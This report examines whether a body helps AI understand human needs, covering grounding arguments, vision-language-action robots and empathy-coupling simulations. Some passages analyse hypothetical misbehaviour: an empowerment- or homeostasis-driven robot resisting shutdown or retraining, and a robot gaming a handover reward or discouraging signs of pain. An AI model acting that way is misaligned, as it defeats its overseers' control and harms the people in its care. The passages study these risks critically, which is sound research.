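# Does a body help AI understand what people need and intend? The arguments and the evidence from robotics

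## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Most AI systems in wide use learned about the world from text, images and video. Robots also learn from records of a machine moving and touching things, and sometimes from their own trial and error. Some researchers think this difference matters well beyond robotics. Their view comes from embodied cognition, a family of theories in psychology. They think concepts such as *heavy*, *fragile* or *tiring* get their meaning from sensing and moving, so a system that has never acted on anything has at best a thin version of them. Some also hope that a machine that has learned such concepts physically will be better at working out what people want and need, and will serve them better.

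An older woman with a sore right shoulder asks a robot to hand her a full glass of water. To do this well, the robot has to represent several things her request leaves out. The glass will break if the gripper squeezes too hard or lets go too early, and the water will spill if the glass tilts slightly. Most adults can comfortably take a glass held out at arm's length and shoulder height, but reaching there hurts her, so it is better to hold the glass low, close and to her left. (The effort, time, pain or risk an action involves for the person who performs it is its action cost.) The robot also has to represent what she is trying to do. She probably means to drink if she has a pill box open in her lap, but probably not if she has turned towards the plants on the windowsill. It also has to represent needs she hasn't mentioned. Perhaps a half-full glass would be easier for her to hold, or she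 has nowhere to put the glass down.

The robot cannot simply use its own body as a guide to hers. The psychologist James Gibson used the word *affordance* for what an object or place lets a particular body do. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) gives the example of a ledge that one body can step onto, another has to climb and a third cannot safely use at all. A robot may learn from its own lifting that full glasses take more force than empty ones. It would still have to learn that this reach hurts this woman, and it cannot learn that from its own motors because they do not ache.

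### The terms

Grounding is a connection between a system's symbols or internal states and the things in the world they stand for. Embodiment here means having sensors and effectors (parts that move or otherwise act) through which a system acts on a physical or simulated world and receives the consequences. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) instead defines embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta's AI research group, defines it much more broadly, including on-screen avatars and smart glasses. This report's definition includes a simulated robot that drops a simulated glass, but not smart glasses that only watch and give advice. The definition matters when reading results because a finding about talking avatars is not evidence about whether a system learns about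 weight by lifting things.

Internal embodiment means that a system continuously tracks and regulates its own state, as a body does with hunger or fatigue. A robot can have arms and cameras without doing this.

An intention is what a person is trying to bring about. One common way to infer it is inverse planning, which means working out which goal would make the person's observed actions sensible. A need is something a person has to have for her health, safety or wellbeing, whether or not she has mentioned or noticed it. A request is what she asks for, and a preference is what she would choose if she had the choice. In the example, the woman requests a glass of water. She may prefer her heavy crystal tumbler to a plastic beaker, but she needs to drink without straining her shoulder, so the tumbler is a poor choice. If her physiotherapist has also told her to keep using the arm, a robot that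 does all her reaching for her may satisfy both her request and her preference without meeting her need for exercise.

Robotics papers often don't distinguish what people need from what they intend. Fung and colleagues, for instance, want an agent to understand what the user needs, either explicitly from what she asks or implicitly from context. This treats a request as a need put into words. It often is, but people can also ask for the wrong thing, which is a large part of why care work is difficult.

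Finally, alignment is the degree to which a system acts in people's interests. Those interests include both needs and preferences, and there is no formula for what to do when they conflict.

### Why words might not be enough

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) is the classic statement of the worry. It concerns programs that manipulate symbols by rules based only on the symbols' shapes, not their meanings. Suppose someone tries to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. A person who already speaks another language might manage it, as cryptologists decipher ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and on experience of the world. A learner with no first language has nothing to draw on, and Harnad thought a purely symbolic program was in that position. He argued that proposing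 to solve this by connecting the program to a camera underestimates how hard it is to pick out which things in the world each symbol refers to, a problem he considered nearly as large as explaining cognition itself.

The solution Harnad sketches relies on the senses. The system stores copies of the shapes that horses cast on its retina, learns which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to the result. None of these steps requires the system to physically interact with a horse. So the grounding problem is a reason to give AI sensors, but the case for giving it a body needs a further argument.

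The step looks more tempting for some words than for others. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes asking his students what *red* means. They can't define it, though sighted children learn it easily from seeing things that people call red. With *heavy*, looking gets a learner less far. *Physical AI*, drawing on the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, ties that concept to the effort of lifting an object and the adjustments that keep the grip stable. If bodies teach anything that pictures don't, it should show up in concepts like *heavy* first. (Whether meaning needs a body at all is a live dispute, and Ma and Narayanan, as their title announces, think that grounding without one is enough for intelligence.)

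### Three claims that come apart

The concept claim is that physical interaction teaches AI systems human-relevant concepts better than text and images do. The generalisation claim is that physical interaction makes what a system has learned carry over better to new situations. The alignment claim is that embodiment makes a system more likely to act in people's interests. The concept claim does not imply the other two, though the three are easy to confuse. A robot could understand what effort is and still fail in an unfamiliar kitchen or be too rough with someone's sore shoulder.

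Suppose a robot has spent a year lifting glasses in one kitchen. Its internal states now track weight, slipperiness and the force at which glass cracks better than those of any model that learned from captions. But it drops things in a flat with dim light and taller cupboards, and in both places it holds the glass out to people wherever is easiest for its own arm. In this case, only the concept claim is true.

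Suppose a manufacturer trains a robot in five hundred kitchens and it also works in a new one, because it moves slowly and grips everything softly, even steel mugs. The robot has generalised without learning the concept of fragility, since it has no state that separates fragile things from sturdy ones. It is not aligned either, since it hands over a glass in whatever way is easiest for the robot rather than for the person taking it.

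The alignment claim can also be true by itself, though the case is a little odd. Suppose a robot trains on one ward of a care home, where staff push its arm aside whenever it crowds a resident, and it learns to stop and wait at any touch. A planner trained only on text and attached to the same arm has never had that correction, so it keeps moving when touched. Embodied training has made the robot safer to sit next to, even though it represents no more about residents' shoulders than the planner does. In another building the robot is nearly useless, because it freezes when a curtain brushes against it.

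The difference between the concept claim and the alignment claim needs the most care, because the word "understand" tends to hide it. A system may read people accurately and still not act for their good. Suppose the robot's makers reward it for completed handovers per hour. If it can tell from the woman's face and slowing arm how much a reach hurts, it can also learn how far she will stretch before giving up, and stop just within that distance to shorten its own movement. Reading her more accurately then makes the robot worse for her. Ma and Narayanan make a similar distinction about intelligence. They allow that an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could count as intelligent, as long as it achieves its goals effectively.

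### From a vision-language model to a robot

Much of the recent evidence concerns one type of robot controller. Engineers build it from a vision-language model (VLM), which is trained on images and text and produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a number. A robot needs commands instead of sentences, and several times a second these must specify how far and in which direction to move its hand, how to turn it, and how wide to open the gripper.

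Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, solved this by writing movements as text. They divided the range of each quantity (three directions of movement, three of rotation, and the opening of the gripper) into 256 equal steps and numbered the steps. Each movement then becomes a short string of whole numbers, including an extra one to signal the end of the task. In training, the model receives a camera image and a question about how the robot should carry out an instruction, and it learns to answer with the numbers from a recorded demonstration. The demonstrations came from 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. The team called the result a vision-language-action model (VLA), a name that is now widely used. A robot's policy is the learned rule that turns what it senses into what it does. The team also mixed the original web data into this training, and found that the resulting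 policy generalised better than one trained further on robot data alone.

Newer systems mostly keep the VLM and change how movement is produced, as *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) also describes. A separate network, the action expert, reads the VLM's internal states and refines random noise in a few steps into a smooth stretch of movement. π0, which *Physical AI* treats as the reference design, combines a VLM of 3 billion parameters with an action expert of 300 million, trained on roughly 10,000 hours of robot data. Training an expert from scratch can disrupt what the VLM has already learned, so some developers keep the expert's error signal from reaching the VLM.

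In this recipe, knowledge flows mainly from the web to the robot. When the team had RT-2 write out its reasoning first, it chose a rock as an improvised hammer and an energy drink for someone who was tired. Both connections came from web data, and the demonstration did not address whether a tired person needs caffeine or sleep. Brohan and colleagues say that the model's physical skills stayed within the range of the robot data. The concept claim concerns the opposite direction, whether robot data teach the model something about weight or effort that it could not have learned from captions. The roughly 6,000 evaluation trials measured how well the robot performed, not whether the model had learned anything of this kind.

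This kind of training also involves surprisingly little interaction. A VLA at work has a body by any definition, but it learns mostly by copying recordings of a robot under a person's control, rather than by trying a grip, noticing a slip and trying again. The recordings contain more than ordinary video because they pair each command with what the robot sensed and what happened next, but the person chose the commands. Some newer systems do learn by interacting. One successor to π0, for example, learns from its own deployment by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. Still, a good deal of the VLA literature supports the description "trained on robot data" but not "learned by interacting".

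### The comparison that would isolate a body

An ideal experiment would make two copies of one model. One copy would act on the world and learn from what happens. The other would get the same amount of data and the same training but could not act. Both would then take the same tests, with a separate test for each claim. These would measure whether the model can predict which reach will hurt, whether it knows what to do in an unfamiliar kitchen, and whether the handover leaves the woman better off. The tests of concepts must not require an arm, because the bodiless copy would then fail even if it understood the concepts.

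Even a hypothetical version of this experiment requires choosing what the bodiless copy learns from. Giving it recordings of the other copy's experience would isolate the effect of acting. Giving it more text and photographs would test the concept claim as its supporters state it, but the two copies would then differ in the kind of data they learned from as well as in whether they acted.

The experiment closest to the version with recordings used video games. It was modelled on a 1963 study in which the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled pairs of kittens so that one walked and the other rode along with much the same view. Only the kittens that walked learned to judge depth. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) applied this setup to neural networks. An active network plays an Atari game and learns from its play.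 A passive network of the same design trains on the same data in the same order, but plays only when the researchers test it. Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for the active one. On average, the two disagreed about the best move in more than three quarters of situations. In a harsher variant, the passive network began as an exact copy of a trained player and then learned from that player's games. Its performance still fell quickly in all but the easiest games.

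The researchers favour the explanation that a competent player rarely makes certain moves, so the data hardly cover them. The passive network's guesses about those moves can be badly wrong, and because it never tries them during training, its errors go uncorrected. When the active player made more random moves, the passive network did relatively better. Similarly, a system that has only watched good handovers of the glass has no evidence about what happens when a hand loosens its grip halfway.

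That is evidence that acting can matter even when the data are identical, but it is narrow. Game controls barely meet the definition of embodiment, the tests measured scores and not human concepts, and the failure is specific to networks that learn to estimate the value of each move, which is not how most VLAs learn. Two learners that see the same things may also differ in more than whether they act. When Walk and colleagues returned to the kitten experiment in 1988, kittens that could not walk around but had toy cars to watch also learned to judge depth. The kittens that were carried in the original experiment may have failed to learn because they paid less attention.

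Other kinds of evidence are further from the ideal. Philosophical arguments don't compare systems. Tests of models without bodies tend to compare them with people. *ENACT* (2025), for example, is a benchmark of 8,972 questions about household activities in a robot simulator, seen from the robot's viewpoint. The best VLMs did worse than people, and the gap widened as the sequences of actions grew longer. But people differ from VLMs in many ways besides having bodies, so the gap alone doesn't show that the lack of a body caused it. These tests are more informative when the model does well, because if a model without a body demonstrably has a concept, it doesn't need a body to have it.

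Studies of infants and of people with unusual bodies make comparisons within one species. But researchers cannot assign bodies at random, and a person who has never grasped a cup still gets tired, feels pain and grows up among people who talk about cups.

With robots and simulators, researchers can run an ablation, an experiment that removes one factor and keeps the rest fixed. But interaction usually brings extra data with it. *EmboMatrix* (2025) reports a gain of 14.2% over a strong baseline for a language model with 7 billion parameters after practice in simulation. That gain is evidence for interaction only if the baseline had as much material on the same tasks, because otherwise the extra practice explains it equally well.

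Studies of robots working with people come closest to the alignment claim, because they can measure whether someone like the woman with the glass ends up better off. But they usually compare one robot behaviour with another and don't examine how the robot acquired its concepts. A robot's body also affects how people judge it. Fung and colleagues cite studies in which users trusted embodied agents more, so a person may rate a robot more highly because it is in the room, even if it serves her no better than a voice from a speaker would.

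## The arguments: does understanding people, or caring about them, require a body?

### Understanding

The best-known argument that text alone cannot teach meaning is about an octopus. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict how one castaway will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that castaway's place. It handles small talk well, but one day the other castaway writes that a bear is attacking him and asks how to defend himself with only some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it does not know what bears or sticks are.

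The argument has three premises. First, meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which usually concerns things outside language. Second, a model trained only on text gets the expressions without the intentions. Third, the expressions alone carry too little information to recover the relation. If all three hold, such a model can't learn what words mean from any amount of text.

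The octopus already has a body, though. It lacks contact with the things the castaways talk about, and being able to see them would help it more than another arm would. So the argument is about grounding, and it applies only to models trained purely on text. The bear example is also out of date, since current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller can reply that the reader supplies the meaning of that advice. But then we can no longer use the argument to predict anything that a model will fail to do.

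In *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, one of his dialogues with the chatbot, Harnad argues that a learner must first acquire some categories by sensing and acting on their members. Once it has names for enough of them to define every other word in the dictionary, it can learn the rest from definitions. A language model has the definitions but not those first categories. In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) holds that such models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, and he doesn't think anyone can add it afterwards from the top down.

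Engineers build VLAs in roughly the order Harnad rejects, language first and movement second. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, point out that people develop in the opposite order. When someone asks for a cup and adds that it is fragile, the listener already knows how cups behave in the hand and how their owners react when one breaks. This is good evidence about how people come to understand the request, but it doesn't rule out machines coming to understand it in another way.

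In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) challenge the premise that a system must have its own grounding to use words reliably, which both arguments need in order to predict failures. They agree that language models have no grounding of their own. But the people who wrote the training text had dropped cups and burnt their fingers, and the model draws on this "pre-grounded" text, which preserves much of what they learned. In the formal version, the model succeeds on a query $h$ when $P_{AI}(h) \subseteq P_{human}(h)$, which means that every proposition a reader takes from its answer is one that a well-informed person could have drawn from reliable sources. Otherwise it hallucinates. This account suggests looking for failures on subjects people rarely write about, such as how a wet glass feels just before it slips, rather than on common ones such as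 broken glasses.

Floridi and colleagues don't think robots escape the problem. They count camera images and force readings as representations too, so by their standard current robots also lack grounding. Human nerves deliver signals as well, however, and the difference they see lies in lived experience and in being answerable to other speakers, which no test of a robot's abilities would settle. (Other philosophers deny the octopus argument's third premise outright. Ma and Narayanan cite Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who think text-only models can pick out things in the world.)

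Ma and Narayanan deny Harnad's premise that grounding requires a body. They break intelligence into motivation, prediction, a grasp of causes and learning from experience, and argue that a program in a consistent digital environment could have all four. To learn about causes, the program must act and see what changes, but running code counts as acting. They imagine a software agent that must earn a sum of money by a deadline. It sells code fixes online, checks which kind of work pays best and does more of it.

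Such an agent doesn't need a feel for wet glass. Ma and Narayanan say that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition, and that a system could in theory get it from images and sound, but they concede that embodied experience may be the only tractable way. For a robot that hands people drinks, this concession matters more than the thesis. It turns the concept claim into a practical question about how much a model can learn about weight and effort from recordings, and how difficult that would be.

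### Would shared conditions produce shared morals?

Even if the robot knows how much a reach hurts the woman with the sore shoulder, it still needs a reason to spare her the pain. Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, argues that having a body would tend to give it one. He is responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose orthogonality thesis holds that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, even counting grains of sand. Cruz accepts that this is logically possible but thinks real systems are very unlikely to turn out that way.

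He begins by arguing that human intelligence, and any other kind that can cope with open-ended situations, depends on a body in constant exchange with its surroundings. For example, the neurons that control a leech's swimming fire too slowly to produce useful strokes when researchers study them without the feedback they normally get from water.

Next, Cruz says that embodied agents live under three conditions. Resources are finite, so agents' goals can conflict. No agent can flourish fully without cooperating with others. And everyone depends on tools, buildings, writing and customs that work only if people follow shared conventions. Cruz thinks human morality grew out of these conditions. When two agents need the same thing, each has to take the other's plans into account, and this raises questions of fairness, reciprocity and retribution. He concludes that embodied AI systems would share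 our moral foundations, and that their values would probably vary no more than human values do.

Very little of this depends on having a body. Programs that compete for time on the same processors also face finite resources and may need to cooperate and follow conventions. Cruz himself broadens the idea of embodiment in a footnote, where he counts perceiving a virtual world as if through a body as equivalent.

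An agent can also face a moral question and answer it badly. Cruz says that two agents that need the same resource may fight, deceive each other, divide it or change their goals. An agent that does any of these has taken the other into account, but deception would be unacceptable in a care robot.

Dogs respond to human emotions, follow people's gaze and are comfortable in human buildings, and Cruz ranks them second only to humans in open-ended intelligence. He attributes this partly to massive artificial selection. Wolves have nearly the same bodies and the same needs, and they live in cooperative packs, but they haven't been bred for thousands of years to live with people. If dogs are a guide to robots, the makers' choices about which behaviour to reward matter more than whether the robot has a body.

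Cruz also excludes some possible counterexamples by definition. He says an intelligence with goals too far from ours wouldn't seem like intelligence to us, and he sets aside special-purpose machines built for immoral ends. But a system can hurt people whether or not they would call it intelligent.

He promises only that AI systems would be aligned with people in the way people are aligned with one another, and he notes that people routinely do immoral things. Societies can live with this partly because no individual is much stronger than everyone else, and because laws and neighbours limit the damage. A very capable AI system might not face the same limits, especially if its owners could run thousands of copies. It might also need other agents less, in which case one of the three conditions that were supposed to make it moral would no longer apply.

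### From fragility to care

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, start from a simpler fact, that physical things break. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A physical agent's sensors, motors and decision-making machinery are part of the world, so events in the world can damage them. The agent is vulnerable.
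2. Some damage is final. Unless the agent makes an effort, it drifts towards states in which it can no longer act. The agent is mortal.
3. To last under these conditions, it needs a drive to keep itself within safe limits. Living things do this with temperature and blood sugar, and biologists call it homeostasis.
4. Over a long and unpredictable future, the best way to stay within the limits is to keep many options open.
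5. Other agents can widen or narrow those options. Where agents depend on one another enough, each does better by keeping the others able to act.
6. An agent that is part of the world has no fixed border around itself. It can come to treat others that coordinate with it reliably as part of itself, and look after them accordingly.

The measure of open options is *empowerment*, the maximum information an agent's actions can carry about its future states. Christov-Moore and colleagues define it only in words. The standard formula goes back to 2005, when Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure (Polani is also one of Christov-Moore's co-authors):

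$$E_n(s_t) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;\, S_{t+n} \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the present state, $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, and $S_{t+n}$ is the state that follows them. The mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the resulting state. The maximum is taken over every way $p(a^n)$ of choosing the actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, whatever it actually does. If the outcome of each action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in $n$ steps. A robot that can reach any of eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment. If a jammed wheel leaves it only two rooms, it has 1 bit. If its battery is dead, every command leads to the same state, so it has 0 bits.

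A vulnerable body gives a drive for self-preservation something to protect, but it does not create that drive. A wine glass can be broken beyond repair, yet it does nothing to stay whole. Animals try to survive because ancestors that did so left more descendants. A robot would do so because an engineer gave it that objective or a training process that favoured it.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also derive a version of the generalisation claim from this reasoning. An agent that has to keep its options open for years needs to know what causes what, beyond remembering which movement worked last time, and causal knowledge should carry over better to an unfamiliar kitchen. That is plausible, but needing a causal model doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn one.

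A drive to stay intact may also set a robot against the people it works for. Switching the robot off reduces its empowerment to zero, just as a dead battery does. If it maximised its own empowerment over a long enough period, it would have a reason to keep people away from the switch and to resist retraining that narrowed what it could do. Christov-Moore and colleagues define final states from the agent's own perspective, so a state can count as final even if outsiders could later restore parts of the system. Being switched off could therefore count as final even if the robot's owner can always switch it on again.

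They acknowledge that an agent with a motive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They answer that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share people's priorities. They don't offer experimental evidence for either answer. They also expect an agent that understands irreversible damage, such as a shattered glass jar, to avoid drastic actions. This caution would be useful in a robot holding a tumbler. But the agent is trying to avoid losing its own options, and shutdown would remove all of them, so the same caution could give it a reason to resist shutdown.

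Systems without bodies have a version of this problem too. Bostrom argues that almost any goal gives a capable system some reason to keep running, since a robot cannot fetch water when it is off. But that reason ends when the task is done, because staying on was only a means to finishing it. A homeostatic drive makes staying intact a goal in itself, so a robot with one still has a reason to keep running after it has brought the woman her water.

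The argument for cooperation depends on how much the agents need each other. Christov-Moore and colleagues include this condition by referring to "sufficiently interdependent" settings. They also mention that people will want AI systems to provide eldercare. But people often need care most when they have the least to give in return. A care robot depends on its charger and on whoever pays for its repairs, and it may need nothing from the person it looks after.

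The idea of an expanding self has a similar weakness. On this account, an agent comes to include others in its self because it can predict them and coordinate with them. A person with dementia may be hard to predict and unable to coordinate, so she would be among the last people the robot included. Even if the robot did treat her as part of itself, it could look after her without respecting what she wants.

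Animals are a good test, since all of them are vulnerable and mortal. Some cooperate closely, but leopards live mostly alone, and chimpanzees that cooperate within their group sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that solitary strategies may be local optima, meaning that they work better than similar strategies but worse than cooperation in the long run. They also say that restricting others to gain options for oneself is "frequently maladaptive". Even if they are right, natural selection has left many animals at those local optima for a very long time, and a robot could end up at one too.

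They also cite a simulation of an agent and its pet. The agent seeks as much variety as possible in its future actions and states. When those include the pet's states, the agent gives up some of its own freedom of action to let the pet move about more. The researchers didn't give the agent an explicit goal of helping, but they chose to count the pet's states, which had much of the effect that such a goal would have had. A designer could similarly make the woman's empowerment part of the robot's objective without making the robot mortal.

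### Giving a machine something like hunger

Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, propose giving AI models internal embodiment as well as cameras and arms. A model would track variables such as its energy, heat stress and arousal, which would change over time and affect its rewards. The team published a paper on the proposal in *Neuron* in April 2026. According to McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, an article from the University of Southern California, the researchers don't think engineers need to copy human biology, only to simulate the regulating role that internal states play in people.

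Their case starts with what internal signals do for people. An animal dies if its temperature or blood sugar strays too far, so these signals matter to it in a way that most sights and sounds don't. They also contribute to emotion, memory and empathy. Current models describe hunger without ever having needed anything. (The team also points to models' failures to recognise people in point-light displays, figures reduced to a few dots at the joints.)

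The lead author, Akila Kadambi, told the university that today's AI systems have "no built-in costs or disincentives". In living things, she said, the need to stay stable and to estimate risks naturally constrains behaviour. The team expects an AI system with similar mechanisms to wait or look for more information when unsure, instead of guessing, and to favour empathic responses over antisocial ones.

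Whether a robot's built-in penalties protect other people depends on whether they track what happens to those people or only what happens to the robot. A robot that tracks its battery to save energy might make the woman reach for the glass if bringing it closer would use more energy. One of the team's proposed benchmarks requires the model to keep its internal state stable by resting or finding food, even when this interferes with its task. A robot that did well on this benchmark might stop to cool its motors while handing her the glass.

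Humans have internal embodiment, but it doesn't reliably make them kind, and hunger and exhaustion can make them harder to get along with. Kadambi and colleagues hope that their approach will reduce behaviour that looks sociopathic, but people with little concern for others get hungry and tired too. A more realistic benefit is getting a system to wait when it is unsure, but that mainly requires a good estimate of its own uncertainty, which it can have without anything like hunger.

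Another part of the proposal answers some of these objections. Kadambi and colleagues want people and models to work as coupled systems, each sensitive to the other's internal states. The woman's discomfort would then disturb the robot's own internal balance, which would give the robot a reason to relieve her. They cite simulations in which agents helped each other only when their internal states were coupled, and Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the same finding.

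### The coupling experiment

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) describes a simulation based on experiments with capuchin monkeys. When a mesh separates two capuchins and only one has food, the one with food will pass some through to the other. The simplest version of the simulation has a possessor, which can either eat or pass food at each step, and a partner, which can do nothing. Each has high or low energy. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, and it stays low until it gets food. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

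The possessor learns by trial and error. Its drive $D$ measures how far its energy is from the desired level, and its reward is the amount by which the drive falls, multiplied by a constant:

$$r_{t+1} = \beta(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of possessor. The first had only its own drive. The second could also see the partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. The third couldn't see this, but had half of the partner's drive added to its own, so that $D = D_{possessor} + 0.5\,D_{partner}$, which they call affective empathy. The fourth had both kinds of empathy.

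Yoshida and Man trained each kind 20 times. Possessors with only their own drive rarely passed food, and seeing the partner's energy made little difference. With coupling, both agents stayed alive for long episodes. Coupled possessors that couldn't see the partner's energy passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it. Coupled possessors that could see it passed food more selectively. Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in a world where the possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions, and in an open field where both agents could move and an accident could immobilize either one until the other fed it.

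In those versions the simulation gave the possessor the partner's true energy level. Yoshida and Man then made it infer the level from an outward "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network produced from the partner's internal state. The possessor had the same network, so it could learn to work back from its own expressions to its own states and apply the same decoder to the partner. They also ran versions with an untrained decoder. In the row of five positions, the pairs survived for these numbers of steps (means with 95% confidence intervals):

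| What the possessor had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observation of the partner only, using raw expressions | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Observation of the partner only, using decoded states | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupling and observation, using raw expressions | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupling and observation, using decoded states | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

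A partner that starts at the desired energy level and never eats would last about 333 steps in this world, so the uncoupled possessors were probably letting their partners starve. Possessors coupled to an untrained decoder's more or less random reading of the partner still kept it alive much longer than uncoupled ones did. Yoshida and Man hadn't expected this and say it needs more experiments.

The main result is less surprising than it sounds. Yoshida and Man's own analysis of the simplest version shows that eating is always the best choice for an uncoupled possessor, so one that learned well would learn not to share. Coupling makes the partner's welfare part of the possessor's reward, so the possessor learns to feed its partner. The experiment illustrates well that an agent can see a need without having a reason to meet it, since the uncoupled observers had accurate information about their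 partner's energy but gained nothing by acting on it.

The experiment is also a poor test of Christov-Moore and colleagues' claim that cooperation is beneficial in the long run. Without discounting, the rewards in an episode add up to $\beta$ times the difference between the drive at the start and the drive at the end. Agents get no reward for staying alive, so a well-fed possessor loses nothing when its partner's death ends the episode. In the open field, each agent had only a weak selfish reason to keep a potential rescuer alive, because accidents hit a given agent about once in 2,000 steps and, with the discount Yoshida and Man used, a reward 100 steps away counts for only about 37% of an immediate one. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards, or that lost something by dying, might have learned to help without coupling.

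The result is still discouraging for the claim that a body alone produces care. The uncoupled possessors had the features of a body that are supposed to matter, including needs of their own and the possibility of failing to meet them, but they didn't help. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier version of the work, concludes that some motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis is necessary. The experiment also doesn't show that care needs a body, because every agent had the same kind of simulated body and only the information and the coupling varied. A program with no energy level of its own could take the partner's drive as its whole objective, and it would have even less reason to keep the food.

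The weight of 0.5 means the partner's need counts half as much as the possessor's own. That may be a fair model of a monkey, but for a care robot, the designers could leave out the robot's share.

The decoder experiment suggests that a body could have the more modest use of helping a system read others. This worked in the experiment because both agents expressed their internal states in exactly the same way. A robot and an elderly woman don't, so the robot would have to learn from people what her wince means. Coupling the robot's drive to the state it infers in her also brings a new risk. If the drive falls whenever she looks comfortable, the robot can gain by discouraging her from showing pain.

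### Needs that nobody puts into words

In the simulation, the partner's welfare is a single number that the researchers chose. For a real person, someone has to decide what should replace that number. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, addresses part of this problem in a 2022 essay, *Brain-over-body biases, and the embodied value problem in AI alignment*. He argues that most alignment research focuses on the preferences people state or reveal through their choices, which are the brain's preferences. The rest of the body has its own evolved needs and priorities, such as fighting infections and keeping its chemistry in balance. People are unaware of many of these "body values", so they cannot put them into words.

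Miller's point is about the bodies of the people an AI system serves, so it would also hold for a system with no body. It is a reason not to rely only on what people say they want. But it doesn't show that what the body evolved to do should always take priority over those stated wishes, since bodies also evolved to store fat and crave sugar, and many people wish theirs didn't.

Older people often feel less thirsty than they should, so the woman may be short of water and never ask for the glass. Doctors have written about this, and a model could learn it from a textbook without ever having been thirsty. But to find out how much she has drunk today, the robot would have to keep track of what she drinks, and she might not want it to.

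## What models without bodies know about effort, fragility and action

Doctors have written about thirst in old age, but people rarely describe how a full glass feels in the hand, or how much heavier it seems at arm's length. If the concept claim is right, models trained only on text and pictures should be weakest on knowledge like this. Psychologists found ways to measure some of this knowledge in people long before chatbots existed, and researchers have since asked models the same questions.

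### Rating words

The Lancaster Norms are ratings of nearly 40,000 English words by 3,500 people. On a scale from 0 to 5, people rated how strongly they experience the thing each word names through six senses (sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations from inside the body) and through actions of five parts of the body, such as the hands and arms. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated about 5,500 words on more general qualities, including how pleasant or exciting a thing is and how easy it is to picture.

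A model can rate the same words, and researchers then compare its ratings with people's, usually using Spearman's correlation. This measures how similarly the model and the people rank the words, for example from least to most connected with the hands. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, did this for 4,442 words with two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 had learned from text alone, and GPT-4 from text and images. Some of the correlations were:

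| What the ratings concern | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | over 0.90 | over 0.90 |
| Ease of picturing | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Actions of the feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median of the 7 general qualities | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of the 11 senses and actions | 0.35 | 0.57 |

The journal version added two Google models, PaLM and an early Gemini. In Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, all four models matched people better on the general qualities than on senses and actions. (The models kept objecting that they had no body to experience things with, so the researchers asked how strongly human beings experience them.)

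The team also checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with one another. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the general qualities, it found no evidence that the model fell short. The same was true of 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on actions. This looks like good evidence that bodily concepts are hard to learn without a body.

But all six successes on senses and actions came from GPT-4, and they included touch, sensations from inside the body, and hand and arm actions. Those are the ratings closest to what a robot needs when it hands someone a glass. For touch and hand actions, GPT-4's ratings matched individual people's ratings slightly better than those people's ratings matched one another. Individual ratings are noisy, so a model that gives something like the average opinion will beat most individuals. Even so, this result is hard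 to reconcile with the idea that a model needs hands to know which things people handle.

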